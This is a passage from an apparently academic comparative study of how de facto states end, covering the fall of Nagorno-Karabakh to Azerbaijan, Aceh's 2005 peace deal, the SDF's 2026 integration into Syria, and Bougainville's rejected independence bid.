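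In 1988, as Soviet controls loosened, the Armenians of Nagorno-Karabakh campaigned for the province to join Armenia. Pogroms and expulsions followed in both republics, and then militias began fighting. The province declared independence in September 1991. Three months later the Soviet Union dissolved, leaving Armenia and Azerbaijan as separate states at war. Other governments recognised only the union republics, so they treated Nagorno-Karabakh as part of Azerbaijan.

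Azerbaijan had about twice Armenia's population and, at first, more Soviet weapons. In May 1992 Armenian forces captured Shusha, a hilltop town from which Azerbaijani guns had shelled the province's capital, Stepanakert. They then took Lachin, which opened a road to Armenia. Azerbaijan won back nearly half of the province that summer, but its government then almost fell apart. A rebel colonel marched on Baku in June 1993, the president fled, and units left the front to join the power struggle. Armenian forces, with men and equipment from Armenia, pushed far beyond the province's old borders that year.

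When a Russian-brokered ceasefire took effect in May 1994, Armenian forces held most of Nagorno-Karabakh and all or part of seven adjoining districts, about 14% of Azerbaijan in total. The war had killed perhaps 20,000 to 30,000 people. In its worst massacre, in February 1992, Armenian forces killed hundreds of Azerbaijani civilians fleeing the town of Khojaly. By some estimates, more than a million Armenians and Azerbaijanis lost their homes.

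Holding the seven districts gave Nagorno-Karabakh a buffer and something to trade in negotiations. It also left Azerbaijan with more than half a million displaced people who wanted to go home, so no Azerbaijani government could easily accept the result.

### A working government with a weak patron

Nagorno-Karabakh, which Armenians also call Artsakh, had about 150,000 people in 2015. It had an elected president and parliament, courts, a university and an army of around 20,000. Its elections offered some choice, and an opposition candidate won about a third of the presidential vote in 2012. The American organisation Freedom House rated Nagorno-Karabakh "partly free" and Azerbaijan "not free" in its 2023 ratings.

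Armenia provided 60% of Nagorno-Karabakh's budget, according to an estimate cited in Caspersen and Gueudet's *'No longer what you used to be'* (2024), and also sent weapons, instructors and conscripts. In 2018, about 94% of Nagorno-Karabakh's imports came from Armenia and 95% of its exports went there, according to Miarka's *Patron-Client Relations in the Post-Soviet Area in the 21st Century*. Armenians abroad helped pay for things Armenia could not easily afford. They provided most of the money for a second road to Armenia, which cost more than $35 million and opened in 2017.

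Miarka argues that a middling state is an unreliable patron. A great power can station enough troops in a de facto state to deter an attack and can dominate the peace talks. Armenia could do neither, and it depended on Russia for its own protection. Both countries belonged to a mutual defence pact, but it did not cover Nagorno-Karabakh because the territory was legally Azerbaijani. Armenia itself never recognised Nagorno-Karabakh and had no diplomatic mission there.

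Karabakh also influenced its patron, Armenia. Two politicians from Karabakh, Robert Kocharyan and Serzh Sargsyan, led Armenia from 1998 to 2018. Kocharyan's predecessor, Levon Ter-Petrosyan, had resigned after his moderate line on Karabakh cost him support. Milošević stayed in power after the loss of Krajina, but an Armenian leader could lose office for offering far smaller concessions. Armenia was therefore a much more loyal patron than Serbia, though it became less and less able to help Karabakh as Azerbaijan grew richer.

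### Oil money and the war of 2020

In 2006 a new pipeline began carrying Azerbaijani oil to Turkey's Mediterranean coast, and Azerbaijan spent part of the income on its army. The military budgets below are approximate.

| Year | Azerbaijan | Armenia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $0.3 billion | $0.14 billion | 2 to 1 |
| 2011 | $3.1 billion | $0.4 billion | 8 to 1 |
| 2019 | $1.9 billion | $0.7 billion | 3 to 1 |

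In 2011 Azerbaijan spent more on its military than the Armenian government spent in total. Armenia could not easily catch up, because by 2019 it was already spending a larger share of its economy on defence than Azerbaijan was. Azerbaijan bought tanks and artillery from Russia, which also armed Armenia. Landgraf and Seferian report that Israel supplied nearly 70% of Azerbaijan's arms imports in the five years before the 2020 war.

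Azerbaijan tested its new army in April 2016, capturing a few heights in four days of fighting that killed at least 200 people. On 27 September 2020 it attacked at full strength, with Turkish advisers and equipment. Its Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones fired guided missiles and returned to base, while its Israeli Harops circled until they found a target and then crashed into it. Nagorno-Karabakh had mostly home-made observation drones and old Soviet air defences. Once Azerbaijan broke through those defences, it could find and hit tanks, guns and supply trucks well behind the front. According to Landgraf and Seferian, the defenders made this easier by bunching their forces together and hiding them badly.

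Azerbaijan won the war with ground troops as well as drones. The troops broke through on the flat land near the Iranian border and then fought their way into the hills. In early November, lightly armed infantry took Shusha, leaving Stepanakert exposed a few kilometres below. About 7,000 soldiers from the two sides died in the 44-day war.

Writers disagree on how far Armenia fought for its client. Miarka writes that Armenia did not commit its armed forces. Caspersen and Gueudet describe an Armenian defence that crumbled, and Olesya Vartanyan, in the De Facto States Research Unit's *How Statelets Die*, writes that Armenia lost most of its army. Armenia clearly did fight and lose, since many of the dead were conscripts from Armenia.

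Russia brokered a ceasefire on the night of 9–10 November 2020. Armenia agreed to withdraw its troops and hand over the parts of the seven districts it still held. Nagorno-Karabakh kept roughly 3,000 square kilometres, less than a third of the land it had controlled. Some 1,960 Russian peacekeepers would guard it and the Lachin corridor, now its only road to Armenia. Their five-year term would renew only if neither Armenia nor Azerbaijan objected, so Azerbaijan could require the peacekeepers to leave in November 2025.

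### From Russian protection to blockade

Some Karabakh leaders hoped that Russia would now become their patron. They made Russian an official language, and the head of the security council publicly named the Russian troops and the local army as the guarantors of security, leaving out Armenia. But Russia did not act like a patron. In December 2020 Azerbaijani troops took two villages where Armenian soldiers had held out and captured about 60 of them, and the peacekeepers did not prevent it. Vartanyan notes that the peacekeepers lived in temporary plastic cabins, while Russia had built solid barracks in Abkhazia and South Ossetia almost at once. Azerbaijan never agreed to a detailed mandate for the peacekeepers, so they had no agreed rules on when they could shoot.

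Armenia was also pulling back. It kept sending money but left security to Russia. In April 2022 its prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, said that other governments were asking Armenia to "lower the bar" on the territory's status. Azerbaijan attacked Armenia itself that September and killed about 200 of its soldiers, and Armenia's treaty allies sent no troops. A few weeks later Pashinyan and Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, agreed to recognise each other's territory within the Soviet-era borders. In May 2023 Pashinyan said openly that he was ready to accept Nagorno-Karabakh as part of Azerbaijan. He wanted international guarantees for the Armenians who lived there, but Azerbaijan considered their treatment an internal matter. Pashinyan had probably concluded that he could no longer protect both Nagorno-Karabakh and Armenia.

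On 12 December 2022 Azerbaijanis who called themselves environmental activists blocked the Lachin road. Landgraf and Seferian write that the Azerbaijani government directed them. About 400 tonnes of goods had been coming in by the road every day, by the local authorities' count. Russian peacekeepers and the Red Cross still brought in some food and medicine, but gas and electricity kept failing. In February 2023 the International Court of Justice ordered Azerbaijan to ensure free movement along the road. In April Azerbaijan set up a checkpoint there, saying that Armenia was using the road to move weapons, and from mid-June it stopped nearly all deliveries. It offered to send supplies from its own side, through the town of Aghdam. The local authorities refused until September because they did not want to depend on Azerbaijan for food.

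Nagorno-Karabakh's leaders gave way on one point. Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, refused to deal with Ruben Vardanyan, an Armenian-born billionaire who had made his fortune in Russia and become head of Nagorno-Karabakh's government in late 2022. The president of Nagorno-Karabakh dismissed Vardanyan in February 2023, but the Lachin road to Armenia stayed shut.

### Surrender and exodus

On 19 September 2023 Azerbaijan announced an "anti-terror" operation, citing landmines that had just killed several of its people, and attacked Nagorno-Karabakh with artillery, drones and ground troops. The local army was surrounded and short of fuel, and Armenia sent no help. On 20 September the Russian peacekeepers arranged a ceasefire under which Nagorno-Karabakh agreed to disband its army and discuss "reintegration". About 200 people had died on each side. Azerbaijani soldiers shot dead several of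 the peacekeepers, including the mission's deputy commander, apparently by mistake. Aliyev apologised to President Putin.

The road to Armenia reopened a few days later. On 25 September a fuel depot near Stepanakert exploded while crowds were queuing for petrol, killing more than 200 people, about as many as the Armenian side had lost in the fighting. The drive to Armenia, normally two hours, took many families 36 hours or more. Armenia registered more than 100,000 arrivals, and estimates of how many Armenians stayed behind range from 50 to 1,000. Most sources had put the population under blockade at 120,000, which was probably too high.

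Armenia calls the exodus ethnic cleansing. Azerbaijan says that people left by choice and could have stayed as its citizens. Nobody has produced an Azerbaijani order to leave, but the exodus was voluntary only in a very narrow sense. These people had just lived through nine months of blockade and a bombardment, and Azerbaijan was arresting their leaders at the border, so they had little reason to trust its offer. Chatham House's *Russia concedes Karabakh for stake in new regional order* (2023) also lists shootings at farm workers and years of threatening language among the reasons to expect that few would remain.

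On 28 September the president, Samvel Shahramanyan, signed a decree to dissolve the state's institutions by 1 January 2024. Officials in exile later declared the decree void, but by then they had no territory or people to govern.

### Why the peacekeepers did not act

Russia's two thousand lightly armed peacekeepers were too weak to defeat Azerbaijan's army, so they could deter an attack only if Azerbaijan believed that Russia would retaliate. By September 2023 it had good reason to believe that Russia would not. Chatham House notes that Russia had not objected to the blockade or the checkpoint. In March 2023 its foreign ministry spokeswoman denied that Russia had ever given the Karabakh Armenians security guarantees, and in July Russian officials endorsed Azerbaijan's position on reintegrating them.

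Chatham House traces the change to the invasion of Ukraine. For decades Russia had kept its influence over Armenia and Azerbaijan by refusing to choose between them. After 2022, Western sanctions made Turkey and Azerbaijan far more valuable to Russia, partly because the overland route to Iran runs through Azerbaijan. Vartanyan sees older causes. Well before 2020, Russian officials were saying they did not want to repeat their experience in Georgia, where recognising two breakaway regions had pushed the country towards the West. The peacekeepers' passivity in December 2020 supports this view, and so does a declaration of "allied cooperation" that Russia and Azerbaijan signed two days before the invasion. Russia had probably never valued Nagorno-Karabakh enough to quarrel with Azerbaijan over it, and the war in Ukraine gave it much more to lose from such a quarrel.

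Putin gave a different explanation a week before the offensive. He said Armenia had accepted that Karabakh belonged to Azerbaijan, so there was little for Russia to do. The argument has some force, because it is hard to defend a de facto state's claim once its patron has dropped it. But the 2020 agreement put Russian troops in charge of the Lachin road regardless of the territory's legal status, and they had let it close.

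Some observers think Russia was punishing Pashinyan for seeking closer ties with the West. Landgraf and Seferian consider this possible, while Chatham House thinks his overtures were mostly an excuse. The timing supports Chatham House's view, because Armenia's most visible gesture toward the West, a joint exercise with American troops, began in September 2023, nine months into the blockade.

### Why good government and unity did not save it

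For years scholars had studied Nagorno-Karabakh's elections and institutions, and some thought that better government would strengthen its case for recognition. Vartanyan observes that after the collapse, discussion turned almost entirely to the illegality of the occupation, and that people now describe the place mainly as a corrupt enclave that deserved to disappear. Vartanyan concludes that how long a de facto state lasts depends very little on how well it governs.

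Nagorno-Karabakh is only one case, so it cannot settle how much working institutions help a de facto state survive. Its courts and schools may have helped keep people in a poor and isolated territory for three decades, but they were no defence against drones or a road closure. They also brought little foreign support, because few foreigners saw them. Azerbaijan blacklisted people who visited without its permission. The European Union had a policy of engaging with Georgia's breakaway regions without recognising them, but it never adopted one for Karabakh. Before 2020, no international monitors lived there to report on daily life or warn of an attack.

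Nagorno-Karabakh's leaders had rivalries, but these were much milder than the feuds in Krajina, and no commander defected as Karuna did in Sri Lanka. Their unity may have done harm, since hardly anyone in local politics argued for a compromise with Azerbaijan. Their quarrel with Armenia was more damaging. After Pashinyan came to power in 2018, he approved whatever money and weapons Stepanakert requested, including some that earlier Armenian governments had refused. According to Vartanyan, some Karabakh officials responded by publicly attacking him and his family. Many of his rivals in Armenia also came from Karabakh, and the bad feeling contributed to his later decision to withdraw support.

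### A weak patron or missed chances?

Armenia's weakness explains the defeat of 2020 better than Russia's focus on Ukraine does, because Russia did not launch its full-scale invasion until more than a year later. Russia's choices matter more in explaining the collapse in 2023. If Russian peacekeepers had kept the Lachin road to Armenia open and Azerbaijan had expected them to resist an attack, Nagorno-Karabakh would probably have survived that year. It would still have faced the end of the peacekeepers' first term two years later, with no army able to replace them.

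Vartanyan puts more weight on the chances that local leaders missed before 2020, when they still had land to bargain with. Landgraf and Seferian count at least seven times that negotiators came close to a full or partial deal. The deals discussed in the 2000s and 2010s would have returned most of the seven districts to Azerbaijan and given Nagorno-Karabakh an interim status, with a later vote on its final status. In 2015 Russia proposed returning at least some of the districts, but Stepanakert obstructed the plan. It also refused to release Azerbaijani detainees, although envoys from Baku repeatedly came to ask for them. Vartanyan judges that the proposals Stepanakert sent to mediators were mostly meant to slow the talks. Pashinyan made matters worse in 2019 when he told a rally in Stepanakert that Karabakh was Armenia.

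The commitment problem again gave the Armenians a serious reason to refuse. They would have given up their buffer at once in return for a vote that Azerbaijan, which was growing stronger every year, could later block. Aliyev had also said many times that he would never accept independence, so a deal might only have moved the front line closer to Stepanakert.

But waiting was also risky, because it could work only if Azerbaijan failed to turn its oil money into an effective army. By 2011, the military budgets showed that such a failure was becoming less likely. A deal then could have put foreign monitors or troops on the ground while the Armenians still had something to offer. It might not have lasted, and it would have been very hard to win support for it in Armenia, as Ter-Petrosyan had found. Even so, it would probably have left more Armenians in their homes than the refusal did. Serious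 talks with Baku began only after the 2020 war, when Azerbaijani troops already surrounded the territory the Armenians still held.

### Peace talks, prisoners and refugees up to late 2026

Russia withdrew its peacekeepers by June 2024. In August 2025 the foreign ministers of Armenia and Azerbaijan initialled a peace treaty at the White House, but the two countries had not signed it by early December 2026. Azerbaijan wants Armenia to first remove an indirect reference to unification with Karabakh from its constitution. Pashinyan has said the signing would follow the adoption of a new constitution, according to APA's *Armenian PM* (2026).

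Other agreements have moved faster. In October 2026 Armenia's parliament approved a deal with the United States on a transport route through Armenia linking Azerbaijan to its exclave of Nakhchivan (Azernews, *Armenian parliament ratifies US-backed TRIPP agreement*, 2026). On 1 December President Trump signed a declaration that the conflict was over (PAN.am, *Trump signs declaration on end of Armenian-Azerbaijani conflict*, 2026). The United States also ended restrictions it had imposed on Azerbaijan 34 years earlier, during the first war (Euronews, *Trump and Aliyev sign Strategic partnership Charter and major deals*, 2026). Retaking Nagorno-Karabakh has therefore done Azerbaijan very little diplomatic harm.

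In February 2026 a military court in Baku convicted 15 Karabakh Armenians after a year-long trial. Five received life sentences, including the former president Arayik Harutyunyan and a former army commander. Two other former presidents got 20 years because they were over 65, according to *Former Karabakh Leaders Handed Long Sentences In Azerbaijan* (RFE/RL's Armenian Service). The charges included genocide, terrorism and waging aggressive war, as Bagirova (2026) reported in *Azerbaijan hands long prison terms to former Karabakh officials*. Later that month the court sentenced Vardanyan, whom it had tried separately, to 20 years.

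Azerbaijan allowed no independent journalists or observers into the trials, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence. The leaders denied the charges. In September 2026 Azerbaijan still held 20 Armenian prisoners, eight of them former leaders of Nagorno-Karabakh. Their lawyer told RFE/RL's Armenian Service that they saw no relatives, independent doctors or Red Cross staff and could make only monitored phone calls. The peace treaty does not oblige Azerbaijan to free them.

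Most of the refugees are still in Armenia, where housing has been their biggest problem. The government first paid a rent subsidy of about $130 a month per person, according to a Crisis Group article republished by Aravot (2025). In spring 2025 it limited its monthly aid to vulnerable groups, and the number of refugees living abroad rose from about 11,000–12,000 to nearly 16,000 by September, PAN.am reported. RCDS's *Housing Solutions for Forcibly Displaced People from Nagorno-Karabakh* puts the number abroad at about 15,000 in April 2026. A Karabakh official in exile has claimed it is 25,000.

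Refugees must take Armenian citizenship before the state will help them buy a home. New Eastern Europe (2025) found that many held back at first because they feared losing the right to return to Karabakh and their property there. By October 2024 only 3,431 had become citizens. RCDS reports that by June 2026, 39,650 adults had applied and 27,296 had received citizenship. Armenpress' *39,650 displaced from Karabakh granted Armenian citizenship, officials say* gives 39,650 as the number granted, but 27,296 is more plausible because the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights' *Memorandum on the human rights of Karabakh Armenians displaced to Armenia* (2026) put the number granted at just over 20,000 in February.

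Armenia's government had issued 8,923 housing certificates to displaced families by November 2026, and families had used 5,279 of them, according to ARKA's *In Armenia, more than 8,900 families displaced from Artsakh* (2026). House prices have risen so much that even in remote towns only large families can buy without a mortgage, according to Caucasian Knot's *The rise in prices has cast doubt*.

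Few refugees are likely to go back soon. The International Court of Justice ordered Azerbaijan in November 2023 to let people return safely, and Azerbaijan says they may return if they accept its citizenship. But no outside body can protect them there. Azerbaijan has suspended or expelled several international agencies, including the UN refugee agency, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Azerbaijan* (2026). It has also demolished many Armenian homes in the territory, along with prominent buildings of the former government.

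## Aceh and north-east Syria, return by agreement

Parent states recovered 12 de facto states between 1945 and 2011, six of them by agreement. Nagorno-Karabakh's leaders turned down such deals while they still had territory to bargain with. Rebels in Aceh, at the northern tip of the Indonesian island of Sumatra, accepted one in 2005, and the Kurdish-led administration in north-east Syria did so in 2026. Both signed after the parent state's army had taken much of the territory they held, so it is debatable how voluntary either return was.

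### Aceh's rebels run out of room

The Free Aceh Movement (GAM, from its Indonesian initials) began fighting for independence in 1976. Its supporters complained that the government in Jakarta took the income from Aceh's natural gas and gave the province little say in its own affairs. The army nearly defeated GAM in 1979, according to PA-X's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2005), an entry in a peace agreement database, but the movement recovered. After the dictator Suharto fell in 1998, GAM spread across most of Aceh, collected taxes and ran many villages.

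Two attempts at peace then failed. A "humanitarian pause" in 2000 stopped the violence only briefly, according to a study from the East-West Center, a research institute in Hawaii. A second ceasefire, signed in December 2002, ended in May 2003 when the government declared a military emergency. Both deals had put off the question of Aceh's final status, and both sides had used the quiet to prepare for more fighting.

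The government then put about 40,000 soldiers and police into the province. By late 2004 GAM had lost a large part of its force, and most of the survivors had retreated to the hills. They could still ambush patrols but governed few people. The government also had a reason to bargain, because a guerrilla force of that size could have kept fighting for years.

Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono, a retired general, became president in October 2004. His vice-president, Jusuf Kalla, had already sent intermediaries to GAM. Kalla took over the largest party in parliament that December, and Yudhoyono kept a hardline general out of the top military post. These two moves left fewer veto players, the people within a state who must agree before it can change policy.

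A few days before the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004 killed about 170,000 people in Aceh, the Indonesian government and GAM had already agreed to meet. The disaster brought foreign troops, journalists and aid workers into a province that the army had largely closed, and neither side wanted to be blamed for delaying the rebuilding. In Sri Lanka, where the Tamil Tigers still had an army, a fleet and a capital, the same disaster led only to a deal on sharing aid, which the Supreme Court suspended. The tsunami, often credited with the peace in Aceh, therefore probably sped up a settlement that GAM's weakness and Jakarta's new leaders had already made possible.

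Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, led five rounds of talks in Helsinki between January and July 2005. He refused to settle for another ceasefire and made the two sides start with Aceh's status. In February, GAM's negotiators began to talk of self-government instead of independence. AsiaNews' *Government, Aceh rebels agree to peace deal* reported that by July they had dropped their demand for independence in exchange for the right to form a political party. The article put the war's death toll at 15,000.

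### The terms of the Helsinki memorandum

The Indonesian government and the Free Aceh Movement (GAM) signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* on 15 August 2005. Jakarta kept control of foreign affairs, defence, national security, monetary and fiscal policy, justice and religious freedom, and Aceh would run everything else. GAM had to disarm within months, but most of what it would get in return depended on laws that Indonesia had yet to pass. The terms dealt with this commitment problem in several ways.

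Under the **disarmament** terms, GAM promised to disband 3,000 fighters and hand over 840 weapons, fewer than one for every three fighters, in four stages between 15 September and 31 December. Once foreign monitors had verified a stage, Indonesia had to withdraw a share of the troops and police it had sent in from elsewhere. If the stages were equal, GAM would risk 210 weapons before it found out whether the first soldiers were leaving. The staging protected GAM only until the end of the year, after which it would have no army and 14,700 soldiers and 9,100 police would remain.

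The monitors came from the European Union and south-east Asian countries. The head of the mission could issue binding rulings on disputes, and Ahtisaari decided any dispute those rulings did not settle. The monitors were unarmed and relied on Indonesia for their safety, so they fell well short of Walter's conditions for a credible guarantor. But they could quickly tell foreign governments who had broken the agreement, when Indonesia needed those governments' money to rebuild Aceh.

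The amnesty was due within 15 days, so Indonesia had to free its prisoners before GAM began handing over its weapons. Any GAM member who used a weapon after the signing would lose the amnesty.

Local parties probably did most to protect GAM in the long run. Indonesian law required parties to have branches across much of the country, which ruled out a purely Acehnese one. The government promised to change the law within 18 months. Former rebels could then win control of the province's budget and appointments, and Jakarta would find that control harder to take back than a promise of good treatment.

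**Resource revenue** was the least new concession. Aceh would keep 70% of the income from its oil, gas and other natural resources, and outside auditors would check the accounts. A 2001 autonomy law had already offered a similar share of oil and gas income, but GAM had kept fighting. The main gas field was running out, so Jakarta had less to gain each year from breaking the agreement.

### Which promises Indonesia kept

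| Promise in 2005 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Amnesty within 15 days | The government freed more than 1,400 prisoners within weeks |
| Disarmament and troop withdrawal by the end of 2005 | GAM handed over 840 weapons and disbanded its armed wing, and more than 30,000 soldiers and police left |
| A self-government law by 31 March 2006 | Parliament passed one in July 2006, with weaker terms |
| Local parties within 18 months | GAM's successor party won the 2009 provincial election |
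| 70% of resource revenue | The law covered oil and gas, and Jakarta added a special fund that was soon worth more |
| A human rights court and a truth commission | Aceh got no court, and set up its own truth commission only in 2016 |
| Aceh's own flag | Aceh's legislature chose GAM's old flag in 2013, and Jakarta refused to accept it |

*Reconfiguring politics* (Aguswandi and Large, 2008) describes the memorandum as an outline of principles. The national parliament had to turn those principles into law, and GAM had no seats there. Under the memorandum, parliament needed the consent of Aceh's legislature for decisions about the province, but the 2006 law required it only to consult the legislature and consider its views.

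Indonesia kept the promises it had agreed to carry out in stages as the rebels gave up their weapons, and those that gave former rebels a share of power. It mostly failed to keep the promises that would have helped victims of the war. Commanders on both sides had reason to fear a human rights court, so few powerful people pressed for one.

The peace has held long after the monitors left in December 2006, the same month Acehnese voters elected a former GAM member as governor. Muzakir Manaf, a former GAM commander, won the post in 2024. The following year Indonesia's home ministry assigned four small islands to the neighbouring province, and Acehnese leaders cited the memorandum's clause on borders. The president returned the islands within two months. Tanamal (2025), in *Aceh peace accord leaves a legacy of mutual understanding, dignity*, wrote on the agreement's twentieth anniversary that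 it still served as a model for other conflicts.

### Kurdish self-rule under American protection

Self-rule in north-east Syria began in 2012, when President Bashar al-Assad pulled his forces out of Kurdish-majority areas early in the civil war. The Kurdish-led administration set up its own councils, courts, schools and police. The Irish Times' *Global Briefing* (2026) called it a remarkable experiment in democracy, but The Washington Institute's *After the SDF* notes growing accusations that some Kurdish officials falsely linked critics to the Islamic State to intimidate them.

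The administration's army, the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), was the main American partner on the ground against the Islamic State. The United States trained it and gave it more than $1 billion. At its height the SDF held about a quarter of Syria, including the main oil fields and large Arab-majority areas.

The United States, the SDF's patron, wanted the Islamic State defeated and its captured fighters kept in prison, but it never backed a separate Kurdish state. Turkey, an American ally, regarded the SDF as a branch of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which had fought the Turkish state for decades. When Turkey attacked the SDF in October 2019, American troops moved out of the way.

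The Kurdish leaders asked for a decentralised or federal Syria and never declared independence. North-east Syria therefore meets Florea's second criterion, a wish for separation, only if that criterion is interpreted broadly.

### From the March 2025 agreement to the January 2026 offensive

Rebels led by Ahmed al-Sharaa overthrew Assad in December 2024. On 10 March 2025 Sharaa, by then president, and the SDF's commander, Mazloum Abdi, agreed to merge the north-east's civil and military institutions into the Syrian state by the end of the year. *From agreement to dissolution* (Alalouni, 2026), a chronology from Syria's state news agency, lists border crossings, an airport and oil and gas fields among the assets the government was to take over.

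The agreement left open how the SDF would join the army, and talks stalled on that point. The SDF wanted to enter as a single bloc, but the government insisted on absorbing its fighters one by one, according to Rudaw's *Damascus, SDF sign second integration agreement, halt fighting* (2026). Only a bloc could still defend the Kurds if the government broke its promises, and violence in 2025 against two other minorities, the Alawites and the Druze, had given Kurds new reason to worry. The government could hardly call the country united while a quarter of it had a separate army.

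Meanwhile the SDF was losing American support. President Trump built close ties with Sharaa, and in November 2025 Syria joined the American-led coalition against the Islamic State. The SDF had been useful to the United States as a partner against the group in Syria, and now the United States had a second one.

Fighting broke out in Kurdish districts of Aleppo on 6 January 2026 and spread to the north-east on 17 January. *Integration or conflict in northeastern Syria?* (Lister 2026) estimates that the SDF lost about 80% of its territory in 24 hours. Arabs made up 65–70% of its fighters, and many deserted or changed sides as Arab tribes rose against it. *Preventing Further Escalation in Syria's North East*, a Crisis Group statement, also describes a rapid collapse in Arab-majority areas, where many people welcomed the government's advance. Like the Tigers after the Karuna split, the SDF could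 not hold land where it had lost the loyalty of local fighters.

On 18 January, with the offensive still under way, Sharaa announced a 14-point agreement that he and Abdi had signed. The SDF had to hand over the provinces of Raqqa and Deir ez-Zor at once, along with the oil fields and border crossings. Its fighters would join the army and police "on an individual basis" after security checks. In return, the SDF could propose candidates for senior posts, and the town of Kobani would keep a police force under the Interior Ministry. Clashes soon resumed. Rudaw reported a Kobani doctor's statement that three children had died in the besieged town for lack of medicine.

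A second agreement followed on 29 January. Dawn's *Syrian government, Kurdish forces announce integration deal* (2026) reports that the main terms were for three SDF brigades to form part of a new army division, with another brigade for Kobani, and for government security forces to enter the cities of Hasakah and Qamishli. These terms were better for the SDF than those of 18 January, although a Syrian official still said fighters would join the brigades as "individuals". Noah Bonsey of the International Crisis Group thought the two sides had found a workable middle ground.

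### The end of the SDF and what survived

The government soon appointed a provincial governor whom the Kurds had nominated. But in mid-February officials had not yet settled what would happen to the SDF's heavy weapons or its border crossing to Iraq, according to The Star's *Analysis-Risk of missteps hangs over US-backed ceasefire deal in northeast Syria* (2026).

Abdi declared on 20 August 2026 that the merger of military, security and administrative bodies was complete. Five days later he dissolved the SDF "as an independent military force" (speech quoted in Reuters, *Syria's Kurdish-led SDF dissolves as part of integration with Damascus*, 2026). *How pressure and months of stalling finally brought about the SDF’s dissolution* (Oweis, 2026) cites sources who said that long American pressure had made it futile for the SDF to keep going.

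Calling the integration "complete" was an overstatement. Political Geography Now's *Syria Control Map & Timeline* (2026) called such claims "greatly exaggerated" and still marked remnants of the SDF and Kurdish police on its map of 30 August. Hundreds of Interior Ministry personnel entered Hasakah only on 1 September, according to Bianet's *Şam SDG'nin lağvından sonra Haseke’de yeni güvenlik aygıtını kuruyor* (2026). A few days later, a Syrian official told Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) that integration was "moving toward completion".

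The brigades are the most important thing the Kurds kept, if they stay together. Chatham House's *Syria on moving sands* found that the SDF had retained some command and territorial control in Kobani and Hasakah while the merger was under way. Hürriyet Daily News' *SDF integration into Syrian state complete* notes that Abdi gave no details of the new chain of command when he announced in August that the merger was complete. The future of the all-female Kurdish force was also unclear, although a Kurdish official had said in January that it would join the Hasakah division.

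The civilian administration has lost its independence. Its staff and offices were passing to national ministries in August, and Kurdish sources told Bianet that the future of self-government was uncertain. Abdi said that work on Kurdish-language education would begin in 2026 (Hadawe, 2026, *Abdi announces end of SDF mission as forces integrate into Syrian Army*).

Kurdish rights rest mainly on a decree, which a president can cancel. Sharaa issued it in January 2026, recognising Kurdish language and culture and addressing the position of stateless Kurds. The Kurdish official Ilham Ahmed objected that "a presidential decree is not a constitution", according to The National's *Syria government and Kurdish-led SDF agree to ceasefire and integration* (2026). Seven months after the decree, the constitution still did not protect those rights, Aldroubi reported in *SDF integration into Syrian state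 marks milestone but key tensions unresolved* (2026). Abdi said the struggle for constitutional protection would continue, according to Xinhua's *Syria's Kurdish-led group announces completion of integration into state institutions* (2026).

### Consent or surrender?

Neither movement would have signed these terms at the height of its power, but they had different options if they refused. GAM's survivors could probably have fought on from the hills, as they had after 1979. GAM also won concessions that Jakarta had previously refused, such as local parties and the withdrawal of most of the extra troops.

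Aceh's return was a bargain made under heavy pressure, but the SDF had much less choice, and north-east Syria's return was closer to a negotiated surrender. In March 2025 the SDF could still negotiate over joining the Syrian army as a bloc. By late January 2026 it had lost most of its land and its oil, the army stood outside its remaining cities, and no foreign government had promised to defend them. Al Majalla's *How the SDF's hand was twisted into Syria integration* attributes the first January agreement to the military campaign and to pressure from Turkey, the United States and Israel.

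The safeguards differed too. GAM gave up its weapons but could compete for power through elections under a law that parliament had passed. The Kurds kept some armed units inside the national army but had no neutral monitors and no secure legal basis for self-rule. It is too early to know whether the Syrian arrangement will last as long as the Acehnese one.

Still, an agreement made a great difference to the people living there. Almost all of Nagorno-Karabakh's Armenians fled in 2023, and most Serbs around Knin fled in 1995. There was no such exodus from north-east Syria after the January agreement. In August 2026, Kurds displaced by the war were even returning home to Ras al-Ain, a border town Turkey had seized in 2019. Al Abdo (2026), in *Kurds weigh hope and caution as Syria’s SDF dissolves*, found that the transition had gone more smoothly than many expected.

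No dataset has an obvious category for a case like this. A coder who followed Florea's treatment of Serb Krajina, including eastern Slavonia, would classify the end of the de facto state in north-east Syria as forcible, while one who looked only at the final document would classify it as negotiated. Aceh is less clear-cut, because the army had retaken most of the villages by 2004 but had not destroyed GAM.

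With north-east Syria included, parent states had recovered 15 de facto states by December 2026. Setting it aside leaves seven that ended by force and seven by agreement, so this one decision determines which outcome is more common. Other disputed cases widen the range:

| Coding of the disputed cases | By force | By agreement |
|---|---|---|
| North-east Syria negotiated | 7 | 8 |
| North-east Syria forcible | 8 | 7 |
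| North-east Syria and Aceh both forcible | 9 | 6 |
| North-east Syria and Anjouan both negotiated | 6 | 9 |

The share that ended by force could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The overall rate of reintegration is the same in every row, at 15 in about 1,080 state-years, or 1.4% a year. The coding matters much more for whether parent states can get territory back without a military threat. Two of the better examples of return without such a threat are Gagauzia, which Moldova granted autonomy in 1994 after very little fighting, and Bougainville, where Papua New Guinea had failed to win its war.

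### Bougainville's return may not be final

Bougainville is an island region of about 380,000 people at the eastern edge of Papua New Guinea. Anger over a huge copper mine fed a separatist movement, which declared independence in 1990. The government responded with a blockade. The war lasted until 1997. *A Turbulent Week for Bougainville* (Brucker, 2026) reports that it killed nearly 20,000 people, though other estimates are lower.

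Bougainville's 2001 peace agreement combined autonomy, disarmament and a later referendum on independence. The negotiators got past their main disagreement by leaving the referendum's effect uncertain. Brucker writes that Australian mediators assured Papua New Guinea that its parliament could block secession, while Bougainville's negotiators came to believe that a clear result would bring international support. Bougainville had disarmed by 2005, 14 years before the referendum, in which 97.7% of voters chose independence.

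On 2 December 2026 Papua New Guinea's parliament rejected the result by 81 votes to 25. Approval needed the support of 75% of parliament, according to Xinhua's *PNG parliament rejects Bougainville region's bid for independence* (2026). Prime Minister James Marape proposed 15 years of wider self-government, after which parliament could consider the question again. Bougainville's government had been aiming for independence by 2030.

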